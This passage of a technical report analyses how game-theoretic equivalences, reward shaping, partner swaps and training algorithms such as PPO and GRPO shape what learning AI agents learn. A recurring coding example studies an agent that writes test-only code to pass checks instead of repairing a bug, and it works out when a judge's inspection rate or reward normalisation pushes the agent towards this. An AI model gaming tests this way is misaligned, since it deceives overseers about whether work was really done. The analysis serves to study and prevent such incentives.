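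Even then, the agents may learn different things, because one game can have several equilibria. Suppose two agents divide ten points by each naming a demand, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than ten. Every pair of demands that adds up to exactly ten is a Nash equilibrium, such as five each or nine and one. Equilibrium selection is the question of which equilibrium the players end up in.

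Equilibrium selection matters less in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, because each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) studies such a game between an agent and an attacker that tampers with the agent's observations. The paper converts a sequential-move version into a simultaneous-move one, matches the strategies one to one, shows that every matched pair gives the same payoffs, and concludes that the approximate equilibria match too. Debate is also zero-sum if a frozen judge always picks one winner. But if the judge learns from its own reward, it is a third player, and the game is generally no longer zero-sum.

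### A threat that nobody tests

A standard example has a company, the entrant, deciding whether to enter a market. If it stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, the incumbent sees this and either accommodates, which gives each company 1, or fights, which costs each company 1. Two AI agents could face the same payoffs in a negotiation where one threatens to wreck the deal. Each cell lists the entrant's payoff and then the incumbent's:

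| | Accommodate | Fight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Enter | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

"Enter, accommodate" is a Nash equilibrium. So is "stay out, fight", because an entrant that expects a fight does better to stay out, and the incumbent loses nothing by planning a fight that never happens. The incumbent can keep the entrant out by planning to fight with probability 1/2 or more.

But once the entrant is in, the incumbent gets −1 from fighting and 1 from accommodating. A combination of strategies is subgame perfect if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. The incumbent's decision after entry is a subgame, and fighting isn't an equilibrium there, so only "enter, accommodate" is subgame perfect. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) lists subgame perfection as the multi-agent version of the principle of optimality, the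 rule that an optimal plan must stay optimal from every state it could reach.

Now suppose the incumbent must choose before seeing whether the entrant has entered. The payoff table stays the same, and one of Thompson's transformations, adding a superfluous move, turns one tree into the other. But the only subgame is now the whole game, so "stay out, fight" becomes subgame perfect.

Learning agents don't check subgames. If the entrant enters with probability *p* and the incumbent fights with probability *f*, their expected payoffs are

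entrant: p(1 − 2f)

incumbent: 2 − p − 2pf.

The incumbent's payoff changes at a rate of −2*p* as *f* increases. If the entrant never enters, this rate is zero, so training gives the incumbent no incentive to change what it would do after entry.

Suppose both agents adjust their probabilities in proportion to these slopes, at the same speed. The quantity p² − (f − 1/2)² then stays constant, which makes the outcome easy to predict. If the incumbent starts by fighting 90% of the time and the entrant by entering 50% of the time, the incumbent learns to accommodate while the entrant is still entering some of the time. If the entrant starts by entering only 30% of the time, it stops entering while the incumbent still fights 76% of the time, and neither agent changes after that. If the incumbent later meets an entrant that does enter, it will probably fight, leaving both worse off.

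These paths are the same whether or not the incumbent sees the entry, because the expected payoffs are the same functions of *p* and *f*. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) proves a related result, that the learning dynamics it studies are identical in games that differ only in payoff terms a player can't influence.

A developer can prevent the agents from getting stuck by making the entrant enter at random in at least 5% of episodes throughout training. The incumbent then keeps learning to fight less, and entry becomes worthwhile once *f* falls below 1/2. If the incumbent can see entry, the developer can also start some episodes just after it.

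### Is the payoff table enough?

Subgame perfection can select different equilibria in two games with the same reduced normal form. Game theorists disagree about whether the reduced normal form or subgame perfection is at fault.

Kohlberg and Mertens, who extended Thompson's theorem in 1986, defended analyzing a game from its payoff table. They argued that a rational player could choose a complete plan before play starts, so a solution shouldn't depend on how someone draws the tree. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger note that every known refinement of Nash equilibrium based on the tree does depend on how it is drawn.

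A small change to the entry game shows how serious the weakness can be. Suppose the entrant can enter carefully or recklessly, and the incumbent sees that it has entered but not how:

| | Accommodate | Fight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Careful entry | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| Reckless entry | 0.5, 0 | −2, 1 |

A sequential equilibrium specifies beliefs as well as strategies. At every information set, a player's strategy must be best given that player's beliefs, and the beliefs must be ones that tiny mistakes by the players could produce. If the entrant picks one of the three options in a single step, "stay out, fight" is a sequential equilibrium as long as the incumbent believes that any entry would be reckless with probability at least 2/3.

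Suppose the entrant instead chooses in two steps, first whether to enter and then how. Careful entry is always better than reckless entry at the second step, so the incumbent has to expect careful entry and accommodate. The entrant therefore enters, and "stay out, fight" is no longer a sequential equilibrium. Splitting the choice leaves the reduced normal form unchanged, and it is the same kind of edit that separates environments A and B in the coding example.

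Proper equilibrium, which Roger Myerson introduced in 1978, finds the sensible answer from the table alone. It assumes that players occasionally make mistakes, and that they make costly mistakes much less often than cheap ones. Formally, every strategy has positive probability, and if strategy x pays less than strategy y, then

P(x) ≤ ε · P(y).

A proper equilibrium is a limit of ε-proper equilibria as ε shrinks to zero. Reckless entry always gives the entrant a lower payoff than careful entry, so nearly all accidental entries are careful. Fighting then gives the incumbent a lower payoff than accommodating, so the incumbent almost never fights, and the entrant enters. The only proper equilibrium is "careful entry, accommodate", however many steps the tree has.

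In 1984 Eric van Damme proved more generally that a proper equilibrium of a payoff table leads to a sequential equilibrium in every tree with that table. *Sufficient conditions for stable equilibria* (2006) specifies that the trees must share the full table, before any strategies are merged. It also notes that stability, Kohlberg and Mertens's solution concept, sometimes leaves out every sequential equilibrium. Mertens later revised the definition. In *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection*, Govindan and Wilson (2025) show that the revised version satisfies backward induction and is unaffected by irrelevant strategies and players. For almost all payoffs in a given tree, any solution that meets these requirements must select stable outcomes.

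Critics of the table reply that backward induction is about the order of moves, which the table leaves out. Swinkels and colleagues take a middle position, because they find that the table keeps some information about that order. In the original entry game, the incumbent gets 2 in both columns if the entrant stays out, so it can choose its best reply to entry without losing anything if there is no entry. Swinkels and colleagues use this property, strategic independence, to define information sets and subgames within the table, and then obtain close counterparts of subgame perfection and sequential equilibrium from the reduced normal form alone. In the entry game, this rules out fighting whether or not the incumbent can see the entrant's move.

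However, a tie may be a coincidence, as in the earlier example with the plan files. If the incumbent has to choose without seeing the other player's move, "stay out, accommodate" and "stay out, fight" are separate endings that happen to have the same payoffs. If a developer added 0.1 to the incumbent's payoff for the second ending, either player would lose by deviating alone from "stay out, fight", which makes it a proper equilibrium. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger conclude that the payoff table isn't enough if only ties created by the game tree should count.

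Quesada (2001), in *The normal form is not sufficient*, rejects the table more directly. Choosing a plan doesn't commit a player to it, so an incumbent that planned to fight still has to decide what to do when entry happens. This is an objection to the traditional defence of the table, which Myerson traced to von Neumann and Morgenstern, that players can choose their plans in advance.

Solution concepts based on sequential best replies, which Battigalli and colleagues describe, account for this. A player has a belief about its opponents at each of its information sets and updates that belief by the rules of probability whenever they apply. A strategy is a sequential best reply if, given these beliefs, no other strategy does better at any information set the strategy allows the player to reach. If the incumbent sees entry before choosing, fighting is never a sequential best reply, whatever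 the incumbent's beliefs, because it would get −1 instead of 1. If the incumbent has to choose without seeing whether the entrant has entered, fighting is a sequential best reply as long as the incumbent is certain that the entrant will stay out.

A defender of the table can answer that this argument works only if the incumbent is certain that the entrant will stay out. If the incumbent thinks there is even a one-in-a-million chance of entry, fighting is worse in both versions.

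Training is closer to Kohlberg and Mertens's picture in one respect, because it adjusts a whole policy to raise its average return, which is much like choosing a plan in advance. The payoff table is therefore a reasonable basis for comparing what two environments reward during training. The critics' concern matters when an agent reaches a situation that was rare in training. To find out what the agent will do there, a developer has to keep the game tree and test that situation directly.

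### Shaping rewards for several learners

A stochastic game is a Markov decision process with several agents, in which the next state and each agent's reward depend on everyone's actions. Each agent i can have its own potential function Φ_i. As with a single learner, shaping only subtracts the starting state's value of Φ_i from agent i's return, so the shaped game is strategically equivalent to the original.

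In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved that potential shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged, however many of the agents receive it. In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) also proved a converse, that if the added reward isn't potential shaping, the equilibria change for some combination of dynamics and original rewards. Their definition of equilibrium requires each policy to be a best response from every state, and terminal states must again have a potential of zero.

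The agents may still reach a different equilibrium. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a game where one agent first chooses between a safe option worth 9 and a gamble. In the gamble, both agents pick one of two actions, and they get 10 if they match and −10 if they don't. Taking the safe option is an equilibrium, and so is matching on either action. The researchers trained pairs of agents for 100,000 episodes and repeated each experiment 100 times:

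| Added reward | What the agents learned |
| --- | --- |
| None | To match, 72% of the time |
| Potentials of 5 at the start, 10 in the gamble and 15 after a match | To match, 100% of the time |
| Potentials of 5 at the start, 10 in the gamble and 15 after a mismatch | To take the safe option, and never to match |
| Plain bonuses of 5, 10 and 30 for entering the start, the gamble and the mismatch | To mismatch |

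With either set of potentials, every policy returns exactly 5 less than without shaping. But the potentials change the rewards that agents receive along the way, which affects what they try. Devlin and Kudenko showed that shaping has the same effect on learning as starting an agent's value estimates at the potentials. A single agent that starts with bad estimates should eventually recover. With two agents, one agent's early choices change what the other experiences, and both can settle in a worse equilibrium. The plain bonuses, which aren't potential shaping, made mismatching worthwhile.

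The unshaped game and the two games with potentials have identical best responses and equilibria, yet the agents reached the best equilibrium from 0% to 100% of the time. This is the most direct evidence that the equivalence test isn't enough when several agents learn.

In *ARMS*, Abboud and Gal (2026) learn a shaping reward by training a model to rank whole episodes in the same order as the original reward does. They then use the model's output as the reward. They argue that if the learned and original rewards rank all episodes identically and the environment is deterministic, each agent's best responses and the Nash equilibria stay the same.

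The argument holds only if the other agents also act deterministically. In the entry game, raising the entrant's payoff for successful entry from 1 to 10 doesn't change how it ranks the three outcomes. But if the incumbent fights 60% of the time, the change raises the expected payoff of entering from 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 to 4 − 0.6 = 3.4, so the entrant's best response changes from staying out to entering.

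Abboud and Gal tested their method on agents finding paths through a grid. It helped the agents learn from fewer episodes, especially when rewards were sparse or there were many agents. But when the agents explored too little, their policies and the learned reward could reinforce each other and produce repetitive, suboptimal movements. More exploration reduced the problem.

### Replacing a training partner

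Developers often swap the agents that a model trains with, for example by replacing an expensive judge with a cheaper one. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023) provide a test in *Who Needs to Know?* for whether such a swap changes the model's incentives. They call two partner policies strategically equivalent for an agent if the agent has the same set of best responses to both.

In the earlier coding example with a learning judge, all judges that inspect more than 20% of submissions are equivalent for the agent, because honest repair is the best response to each of them. A developer can replace a judge that inspects 50% with one that inspects 30% without changing the optimal policy. With a judge that inspects 10%, test-only code becomes the best response.

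Lauffer and colleagues also define a stricter version, in which the best responses must earn the same payoff with both partners. The judges that inspect 50% and 30% meet this standard, since honest repair earns 0.6 with each. But test-only code earns 0.6 less than honest repair with the first judge and only 0.2 less with the second, so an agent that is still learning has a much weaker incentive to choose honest repair after the swap. The researchers leave the study of agents that respond imperfectly for future work.

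In a one-step game, a developer can find groups of equivalent partners by listing the partner's policies and working out the best responses to each. Longer games have too many policies for this, so Lauffer and colleagues work backwards from the last step. For each situation the agent could be in, their algorithm groups the partner's possible actions by which replies are best and what those replies earn. It then moves back one step and combines each earlier action with these groups instead of with every possible continuation. Two partner policies stay in the same group if the same actions are best now, earn the same amount, and lead only to situations where the two policies are still grouped together. The algorithm has to track payoffs because the best action now depends on how much each later situation is worth.

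They applied the method to small versions of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen:

| Kitchen | Groups | What the agent has to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One cook adds a tomato and the other adds an onion one step later | 2 | Who brings which ingredient |
| Both cooks need the same central tile | 2 | Who uses the tile first |
| The cooks walk around a central island | 1 | Nothing |
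| The tomato and onion kitchen, but the cooks can't see each other | 6 | Who brings which ingredient, and at which of three times |

The island kitchen is the surprising case, since the cooks can choose different ingredients, pots and routes. But they don't need to agree beforehand, because each can watch the other and adapt in time. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that a partner's habits matter in Overcooked only when both cooks must choose at the same moment between incompatible plans. They suggest that this explains why agents trained without human data cooperate fairly well with people in the game.

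The counts cover only partners that play well. In the island kitchen, the partners in the single group all play subgame-perfect strategies, which respond sensibly even after an unexpected move. A clumsy or stubborn partner might call for a different response, so the result doesn't show that all partners are interchangeable. The number of groups also grows quickly if partners can randomise. If two agents earn 1 for picking the same action out of ten, every non-empty set of actions is the exact set of best responses to some partner, so there are 1,023 groups.

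If the new partner will keep learning, the developer has to compare both its rewards and its current policy with the old partner's. Two judges might both inspect half of all submissions today. If only one of them loses reward for each inspection, that judge will learn to inspect less once the agent starts repairing honestly, and the agent's incentives will change.

### Inferring incentives from behaviour

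A developer knows the rewards in its own environments, but may not know what rewards shaped a human partner or another company's model. Watching these partners play reveals little about their payoffs. For example, if the entrant always stays out, the incumbent's behaviour is consistent with any payoffs after entry.

Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with a stag hunt. Two players can hunt a stag together or each hunt a hare, and in the original game both "stag, stag" and "hare, hare" are equilibria. An observer who only sees them hunt stags learns that neither would gain by switching alone. This is also true in a game where hunting stags is always best, so that "hare, hare" isn't an equilibrium, and in a game with new equilibria in which the players hunt different animals. An agent trained on the inferred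 rewards could therefore behave quite differently from the original players in a new environment.

Their remedy is to assume that players get a bonus for randomness, so that every action has some probability and how often players choose it gives information about its payoff. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) shows when this behaviour identifies the rewards uniquely and describes the set of possible rewards when it doesn't. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) shows that an observer can sometimes infer both the rewards and the degree of randomness, once the overall size of the reward parameters is fixed. This fails if the players choose completely at random, because their behaviour then reveals nothing about their preferences.

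Watching the same agent with different partners also helps. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) shows that seeing each agent in two sufficiently different groups can identify its own rewards up to a constant. Without extra evidence like this, it is safer to look for rewards that fit the behaviour, as *MA-UITD* (2026) does, than to claim to have found the true ones.

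An observer who can intervene learns more than one who can only watch. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025), a principal who doesn't know the agents' payoffs offers them payments and watches how they adapt. The agents are no-regret learners, meaning that over time they do about as well on average as the best fixed action would have done. The principal can learn the game up to strategic equivalence, which is enough to find its approximate Nash equilibria.

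## Why learning algorithms treat equivalent environments differently

Two environments with the same reduced form have the same best policies. But a learning algorithm starts with some policy, tries actions, and makes the better ones slightly more likely, rather than choosing a policy from the full payoff table. How an environment divides up the choices can therefore change how the policy develops during training, and sometimes which policy the algorithm finally learns.

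### One training step in A and B

Environments A and B from the coding example offer honest repair, test-only code and reporting failure in one step and in two steps, with no discounting here. Suppose the agent stores one number, called a logit, for each action at each decision, and picks actions with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of their logits. This is a softmax policy. Policy-gradient methods, the usual way to train language models by reinforcement learning, change each logit in proportion to its effect on the expected return. For action a, that effect is

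P(reaching the decision) · π(a) · [Q(a) − V],

where π(a) is the probability of the action, Q(a) is the expected return after taking it, and V is the average expected return at that decision. The algorithm multiplies this by a learning rate η and adds the result to the logit.

If all logits start at zero, the agent in A picks each option a third of the time, and its average return is 0.4. Test-only code also returns 0.4, so its logit doesn't move. The logit for honest repair rises by 1/3 × 0.2 × η = 0.067η, and the logit for reporting failure falls by the same amount. For a small step, these two changes cancel in the softmax formula, so the probability of test-only code stays at a third.

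In B, the same agent attempts the bug half the time. An attempt is worth 0.5 on average, so the starting return is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35. The changes are:

| Action in B | Change in logit, divided by η |
| --- | --- |
| Attempt | 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.35) = 0.075 |
| Report failure | 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.35) = −0.075 |
| Honest repair | 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.025 |
| Test-only code | 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.5) = −0.025 |

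When two actions start out equally likely, a small change in the gap between their logits changes each probability by a quarter as much. The probability of an attempt therefore rises by 0.0375η, and the share of attempts that use test-only code falls by 0.0125η. Overall, the probability of test-only code changes by

0.5 × 0.0375η − 0.5 × 0.0125η = 0.0125η.

The same training step doesn't change how often the agent writes test-only code in A, but makes it more common in B. In B, attempting earns more reward on average than reporting failure, so training makes attempts more common, and half of that increase goes to test-only code. Training also makes test-only code less likely at the second decision, but this effect is smaller, partly because the agent reaches that decision only half the time.

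The two agents also start with different behaviour, which could explain the result by itself. The next table checks this by starting B with A's behaviour, and by giving A a second, identical way to report failure, so that its agent starts with B's behaviour:

| Environment and starting policy | Test-only code at the start | Average return | Change in percentage points, divided by η |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
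| A, even choices | 33.3% | 0.40 | 0 |
| B, starting with A's behaviour | 33.3% | 0.40 | +0.37 |
| A with a duplicate report option, even choices | 25% | 0.35 | +0.31 |
| B, even choices | 25% | 0.35 | +1.25 |

Test-only code gains more in B from either starting point. The starting behaviour matters, but so does the shared decision to attempt the bug.

If training continues in small steps, test-only code in B rises from 25% to about 29% of episodes before it declines, while in A it declines from the start. Training eventually favors honest repair in both environments, so a developer who trains for long enough sees no difference but might see one by stopping early. Real language models share much more than one logit between options, because the same weights produce every token.

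### Agents that never become perfect

Some models of behaviour assume that an agent always has some chance of making a mistake, but makes a mistake less often the more payoff it loses. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, define an equilibrium in which each player chooses better strategies more often, according to a statistical rule, and expects the others to do the same. In the common logit version, the probability of a strategy is proportional to exp(λ × expected payoff). When the sensitivity λ is zero, players choose completely at random, and as λ grows, the equilibria approach Nash equilibria.

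*Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1998) extends the rule to games with several moves by applying it separately at each information set. The player takes its own future mistakes into account, as if a different person would make each later choice. McKelvey and Palfrey note that the model's predictions systematically violate the principle that inessential changes to a game tree shouldn't affect play.

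With λ = 5, the agent in A picks honest repair 66.5% of the time, test-only code 24.5% and reporting failure 9.0%. In B, an agent that has attempted the bug chooses honest repair 73.1% of the time, so an attempt is worth 0.731 × 0.6 + 0.269 × 0.4 = 0.546. The probability of reporting failure is then

exp(5 × 0.2) / [exp(5 × 0.2) + exp(5 × 0.546)] = 15.0%.

Two other kinds of policy from the comparison of reward functions give different answers. A Boltzmann policy values an attempt at 0.6, what it would be worth if the agent made no later mistakes. A maximum-entropy policy adds a bonus for randomness, including the randomness of later choices:

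| How often the agent reports failure | A | B | A with a duplicate report option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit choice at each decision | 9.0% | 15.0% | 16.5% |
| Boltzmann policy | 9.0% | 11.9% | 16.5% |
| Maximum-entropy policy | 9.0% | 9.0% | 16.5% |
| Optimal policy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Splitting a choice into several steps doesn't affect the maximum-entropy policy, because the entropy of a sequence of choices is the entropy of the first choice plus the expected entropy of the rest. The total entropy bonus therefore depends only on how often the policy ends up choosing each option, not on how many steps the choice takes. Duplicating an option does affect the policy, because choosing randomly between the copies adds entropy and so increases the bonus.

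Both edits can leave the effect of a penalty for drifting from a starting model unchanged. In the earlier example with such a penalty, the agent in B reported failure 16.5% of the time because its starting model did so half the time. If the starting model had reported failure a third of the time in every version, whether through one option or two, the trained agent would have reported it 9.0% of the time in each.

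Skalse and colleagues proved that the changes to the reward function that preserve a Boltzmann policy are exactly those that preserve a maximum-entropy policy. But their theorem assumes a fixed environment, and the two policies respond differently when a developer splits one decision into several. Whether an edit is harmless therefore depends on how the agent falls short of optimal choice, which a developer has to know before judging the edit.

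The differences shrink as agents improve. Under logit choice, the rate at which the agent reports failure differs between A and B by 16.7 percentage points at λ = 0 and 6.0 at λ = 5. At λ = 20, the rate is below 0.04% of episodes in both.

### Expecting others to play at random

When several agents learn, each may start out facing partners that act almost at random. Cognitive hierarchy models describe reasoning about such partners. A level-0 player chooses at random, and a player at any higher level chooses the best response to a mixture of the lower levels.

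*Cognitive hierarchies for games in extensive form* (Lin and Palfrey, 2024) extends the model to games with several moves, in which players update their beliefs about each other's level as they play. It includes two games with the same reduced normal form. When the players move in turn, those at level 3 and above reach an outcome worth 8 to the first player and 4 to the second. When both players choose complete plans at the start, all players above level 0 reach an outcome worth 2 and 5. The difference arises because the level-0 second player, who chooses at random, has eight full strategies in one game and six merged ones in the other.

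Battigalli (2026), in *Reduced strategies and cognitive hierarchies in the extensive and normal form*, explains the effect with a smaller example. In AI terms, an agent can do a job alone, which gives it and its partner 2 each, or hand the job over. The partner then either declines or accepts and picks one of two tools. Both get 7 if the partner picks the right tool, and 0 if it declines or picks the wrong one.

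A partner that chooses at random at each step succeeds with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Handing over the job is then worth 7/4 = 1.75, so the agent does better alone. If the developer merges the partner's two decisions into one choice among declining, using the right tool and using the wrong tool, a random partner succeeds with probability 1/3. Handing over the job is then worth 7/3 ≈ 2.33, so it becomes the agent's best response.

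Battigalli shows that the model gives the same predictions for any two games with the same full payoff table, in which no strategies have been merged. Choosing evenly from the full table is the same as choosing evenly at each step. This can fail after merging, because some merged strategies stand for more of the original ones than others. Declining corresponds to two full strategies, one for each tool the partner would have picked, so it gets half the weight in the full table and a third in the reduced one. This is also why the average return under even choices was 0.35 in B and 0.4 in A. If every merged strategy stands for the same number of full strategies, the predictions agree.

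The disagreement can disappear at higher levels. A level-2 agent in the two-step version knows that some partners are competent, and hands over the job unless it thinks more than about 95% of partners choose at random. In self-play, handing over becomes worthwhile once the partner's success rate rises from 1/4 to 2/7, so the agent's initial preference for working alone may not last long.

Lin and Palfrey also apply their model to centipede games, in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop and take the larger share of a growing prize. A player with three turns who chooses randomly move by move stops at the first turn half the time, but one who picks randomly among four plans (stop at the first, second or third turn, or never) does so only a quarter of the time. The model therefore predicts that many such games end earlier when people play them move by move. In data from an earlier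 experiment, this happened in all three games where the model predicted it, and not in a fourth where the model did not predict it. Lin (2024) tested two strategically equivalent versions of a different game, and the differences in behaviour again matched the prediction.

### An experiment with shaped rewards

Potential shaping provides a cleaner test of learning algorithms than splitting a decision does, because it leaves the policy ordering, options, observations and dynamics unchanged. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents with several versions of the same reward and preregistered their main comparisons.

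The agent must cross a 9 × 9 grid to reach a goal in the opposite corner. A barrier with one opening blocks the way. The barrier is a wall in SimpleCrossing and lava in LavaCrossing, where stepping into the lava ends the episode with no reward. The map changes every episode, and the agent has no memory and sees only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 area around it. It gets a reward between 0.1 and 1 for reaching the goal, with more for arriving sooner, and the episode stops after 324 steps.

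All agents learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, with identical settings. The researchers compared four rewards:

- the task reward alone;
- the task reward with shaping by straight-line distance to the goal;
- the task reward with shaping by the length of the shortest path around walls and lava;
- the task reward with a plain bonus for each move that reduces the straight-line distance, and no charge for moving away.

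Both potentials rise from −1 at the start to zero at the goal, and are also zero in the lava, as the shaping theorem requires. The plain bonus isn't potential shaping and served as a control. The time limit makes the invariance slightly inexact, because an episode that runs out of time keeps about 4% of its last potential.

The study's main measure was the area under the learning curve, which is 1 for an agent that succeeds every time from the start and 0 for one that never does. The table gives the average over ten runs, with the number of runs that never learned the task in brackets:

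| Added reward | Lava, 7 × 7 view | Lava, 5 × 5 view | Wall, 7 × 7 view | Wall, 5 × 5 view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.56 (1) | 0.44 (2) | 0.89 (0) | 0.94 (0) |
| Straight-line shaping | 0.45 (3) | 0.45 (1) | 0.90 (0) | 0.82 (0) |
| Shortest-path shaping | 0.84 (0) | 0.79 (0) | 0.88 (0) | 0.65 (3) |
| Plain bonus | 0.00 (10) | not tested | 0.00 (10) | not tested |

With either view, shortest-path shaping beat both straight-line shaping and no shaping on LavaCrossing, by 0.27 to 0.39. After correction for multiple comparisons, the p-values ranged from 0.007 to 0.0499, so the weakest result is borderline. Straight-line shaping had no detectable benefit on either task.

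The main obstacle on LavaCrossing was finding the opening. With the larger view and no shaping, deaths in the lava became rare after early training, and most remaining failures were episodes that ran out of time. In 88% of those, the agent never got past the lava. Shortest-path shaping leads the agent to the opening, while straight-line shaping can lead it to the barrier. Both potentials use a map the agent can't see, so some of the benefit may come from the extra information.

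Straight-line shaping also made the agent enter the lava more often early in training. With the larger view, 53.3% of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava, compared with 22.5% without shaping and 28.9% with shortest-path shaping. The potential is zero in the lava and negative everywhere else, so falling in raises it. Halfway to the goal, stepping into the lava adds about 0.5 to the reward, while the best step towards the goal adds about 0.12. The discounted shaping rewards sum to 1 whether the episode ends in the lava or at the goal, so this difference doesn't affect the total.

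PPO, however, judges an action before the whole sum of rewards has arrived, using a learned estimate of each state's value, called the critic. With the study's settings, each step counts 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.94 times as much as the one before. Suppose the critic still predicts zero everywhere, and an agent halfway to the goal wanders without getting any closer. Shaping gives it 0.005 per step. With the environment's true discount of 0.99, these rewards add up to 0.005/0.01 = 0.5, the same as dying gives. With PPO's weights, they add up to 0.005/0.0595, or about 0.08, so PPO rates dying well above wandering until the critic has learned to correct for this.

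It is hard to make the agent avoid lava more by changing the potential. The researchers tried lowering the potential next to the lava, but this didn't improve learning. Shaping can't directly punish the step into the lava, because the potential there has to be zero, and lowering the potential nearby also penalises the agent for taking the only way through.

The most puzzling failures were on the easier task, with the 5 × 5 view. Three of the ten agents with shortest-path shaping never learned to cross the wall, although all ten without shaping did. Those three walked in loops until time ran out. A negative potential gives the agent a small reward at every step, even when it stands still. In the failed runs, agents collected more undiscounted reward in episodes that timed out (2.51 to 2.77) than in episodes where they reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14).

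The small reward seemed to explain the loops, so the researchers added 1 to every potential except those of final states, which turns the reward into a small penalty. Two of ten agents still never learned, so the reward can't be the whole cause, and the researchers left the question open. Other possible causes are that the critic can't learn the shaped values from such a small view, or that the software's reward normalisation gave shaping the wrong scale.

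All 20 agents with the plain bonus failed. An agent that moves back and forth between two cells collects the bonus on every move towards the goal and loses nothing on the way back. The discounted total can reach about 2, comparable to the return for reaching the goal, so the bonus can change the best policy. When shaping uses the same distances, one round trip adds at most about 0.06.

The study covers two small tasks with ten random seeds per condition and a single PPO configuration. The results on deaths and loops are exploratory, since the registered comparisons were mainly about learning speed. A registered test gave no evidence that shaping helps more when the agent sees less, but its intervals were wide. These limits make it hard to say how large such effects would be elsewhere, but one clear case is enough to show that an unchanged policy ordering doesn't guarantee unchanged learning.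 Bahrpeyma describes a 2023 study that also found settings in which potential shaping substantially harmed performance.

### Shaping as a change of starting point

However, Eric Wiewiora proved in 2003 that a learner with shaped rewards behaves exactly like one with the original rewards and the potentials added to its initial value estimates. Any effect of shaping on learning therefore seems to be one that different initial estimates could also produce.

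The shaped version of environment B from the comparison of reward functions shows how this works. Its discount was 0.9, and its potentials were 0.5 at the start, 1 while attempting and 0 when finished. Many algorithms learn from the temporal-difference error, which is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, minus the estimate for the current one. The table compares an unshaped learner that uses the potentials as its first estimates with a shaped learner that starts from zero:

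| Action | Unshaped learner's error | Shaped learner's error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempt | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.4 + 0 − 0 = 0.4 |
| Report failure | 0.2 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.3 | −0.3 + 0 − 0 = −0.3 |
| Honest repair | 0.6 + 0 − 1 = −0.4 | −0.4 + 0 − 0 = −0.4 |
| Test-only code | 0.4 + 0 − 1 = −0.6 | −0.6 + 0 − 0 = −0.6 |

The errors match, so the learners make the same updates, and their estimates stay exactly one potential apart. The general proof replaces every estimate V(s) with V(s) − Φ(s):

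r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Wiewiora's result applies to learners that keep a separate estimate for each state and action. The two learners being compared must receive the same experience and choose actions by comparing the estimates within a state, where the potential cancels. Khabibullaev and Dandekar give a version for methods with a critic, such as PPO. Their version also requires a potential of zero in final states, correct handling of time limits, and rewards that the software doesn't normalise.

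These conditions explain why the result is consistent with the experiment. All the agents started with the same kind of untrained critic, so in Wiewiora's terms those with shaped rewards and those without had different starting guesses. The critic, a neural network, also couldn't easily adjust for the difference, because the potential depended on the agent's position on the full map and the critic saw only part of that map. The software also normalised rewards, which makes the equivalence approximate.

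If developers can compute the potential, they can subtract it from the critic's output in the shaped environment. Training then makes the same updates as it would without shaping, provided the result's other conditions hold. This removes any harm from shaping, but also any benefit.

Adding a constant to the potential can affect learning, even though it might look harmless for the same reason that adding one to every return does. Bahrpeyma points out that, because the potential of final states must stay at zero, the shift changes the immediate reward for ending an episode and the size of the first rewards the agent sees.

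### What the algorithm cancels and what it adds

Training software usually transforms rewards before using them, which can remove a difference between two environments or create one. The simplest transformation subtracts a baseline, such as the average return. Suppose a developer adds 100 to every return in A. Without a baseline, the algorithm strongly reinforces whatever action it samples, good or bad. The effects of the added 100 cancel on average, so the expected update doesn't change, but individual updates become much noisier. Subtracting the average return removes both the 100 and the extra noise.

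Doubling the rewards doubles the size of a plain policy-gradient step, much like doubling the learning rate. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training language models, removes this effect too. It samples several responses to the same prompt and turns each reward r into

(r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Any positive multiplier and any added constant cancel, even if they differ from prompt to prompt. This can remove strategically relevant changes as well as irrelevant ones, because different multipliers can change which policy is best when one model trains on several environments.

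In the earlier half-and-half mixture of the original check and a weak one, doubling the rewards under the original check made honest repair the best policy instead of test-only code. Suppose every response in a group faces the same check. GRPO then cancels the doubling, and the developer's correction has no effect. For a model that splits evenly between honest repair and test-only code, large groups give these advantages for honest repair over test-only code:

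| | Original check | Weak check | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original rewards | +0.20 | −0.30 | −0.05 |
| Rewards doubled under the original check | +0.40 | −0.30 | +0.05 |
| Either version after GRPO's normalisation | +0.27 | −0.62 | −0.17 |

Normalisation strengthens the push towards test-only code compared with the original rewards. Rewards vary less under the weak check, where test-only code nearly always succeeds, so GRPO divides by a smaller standard deviation and gives episodes with that check more weight.

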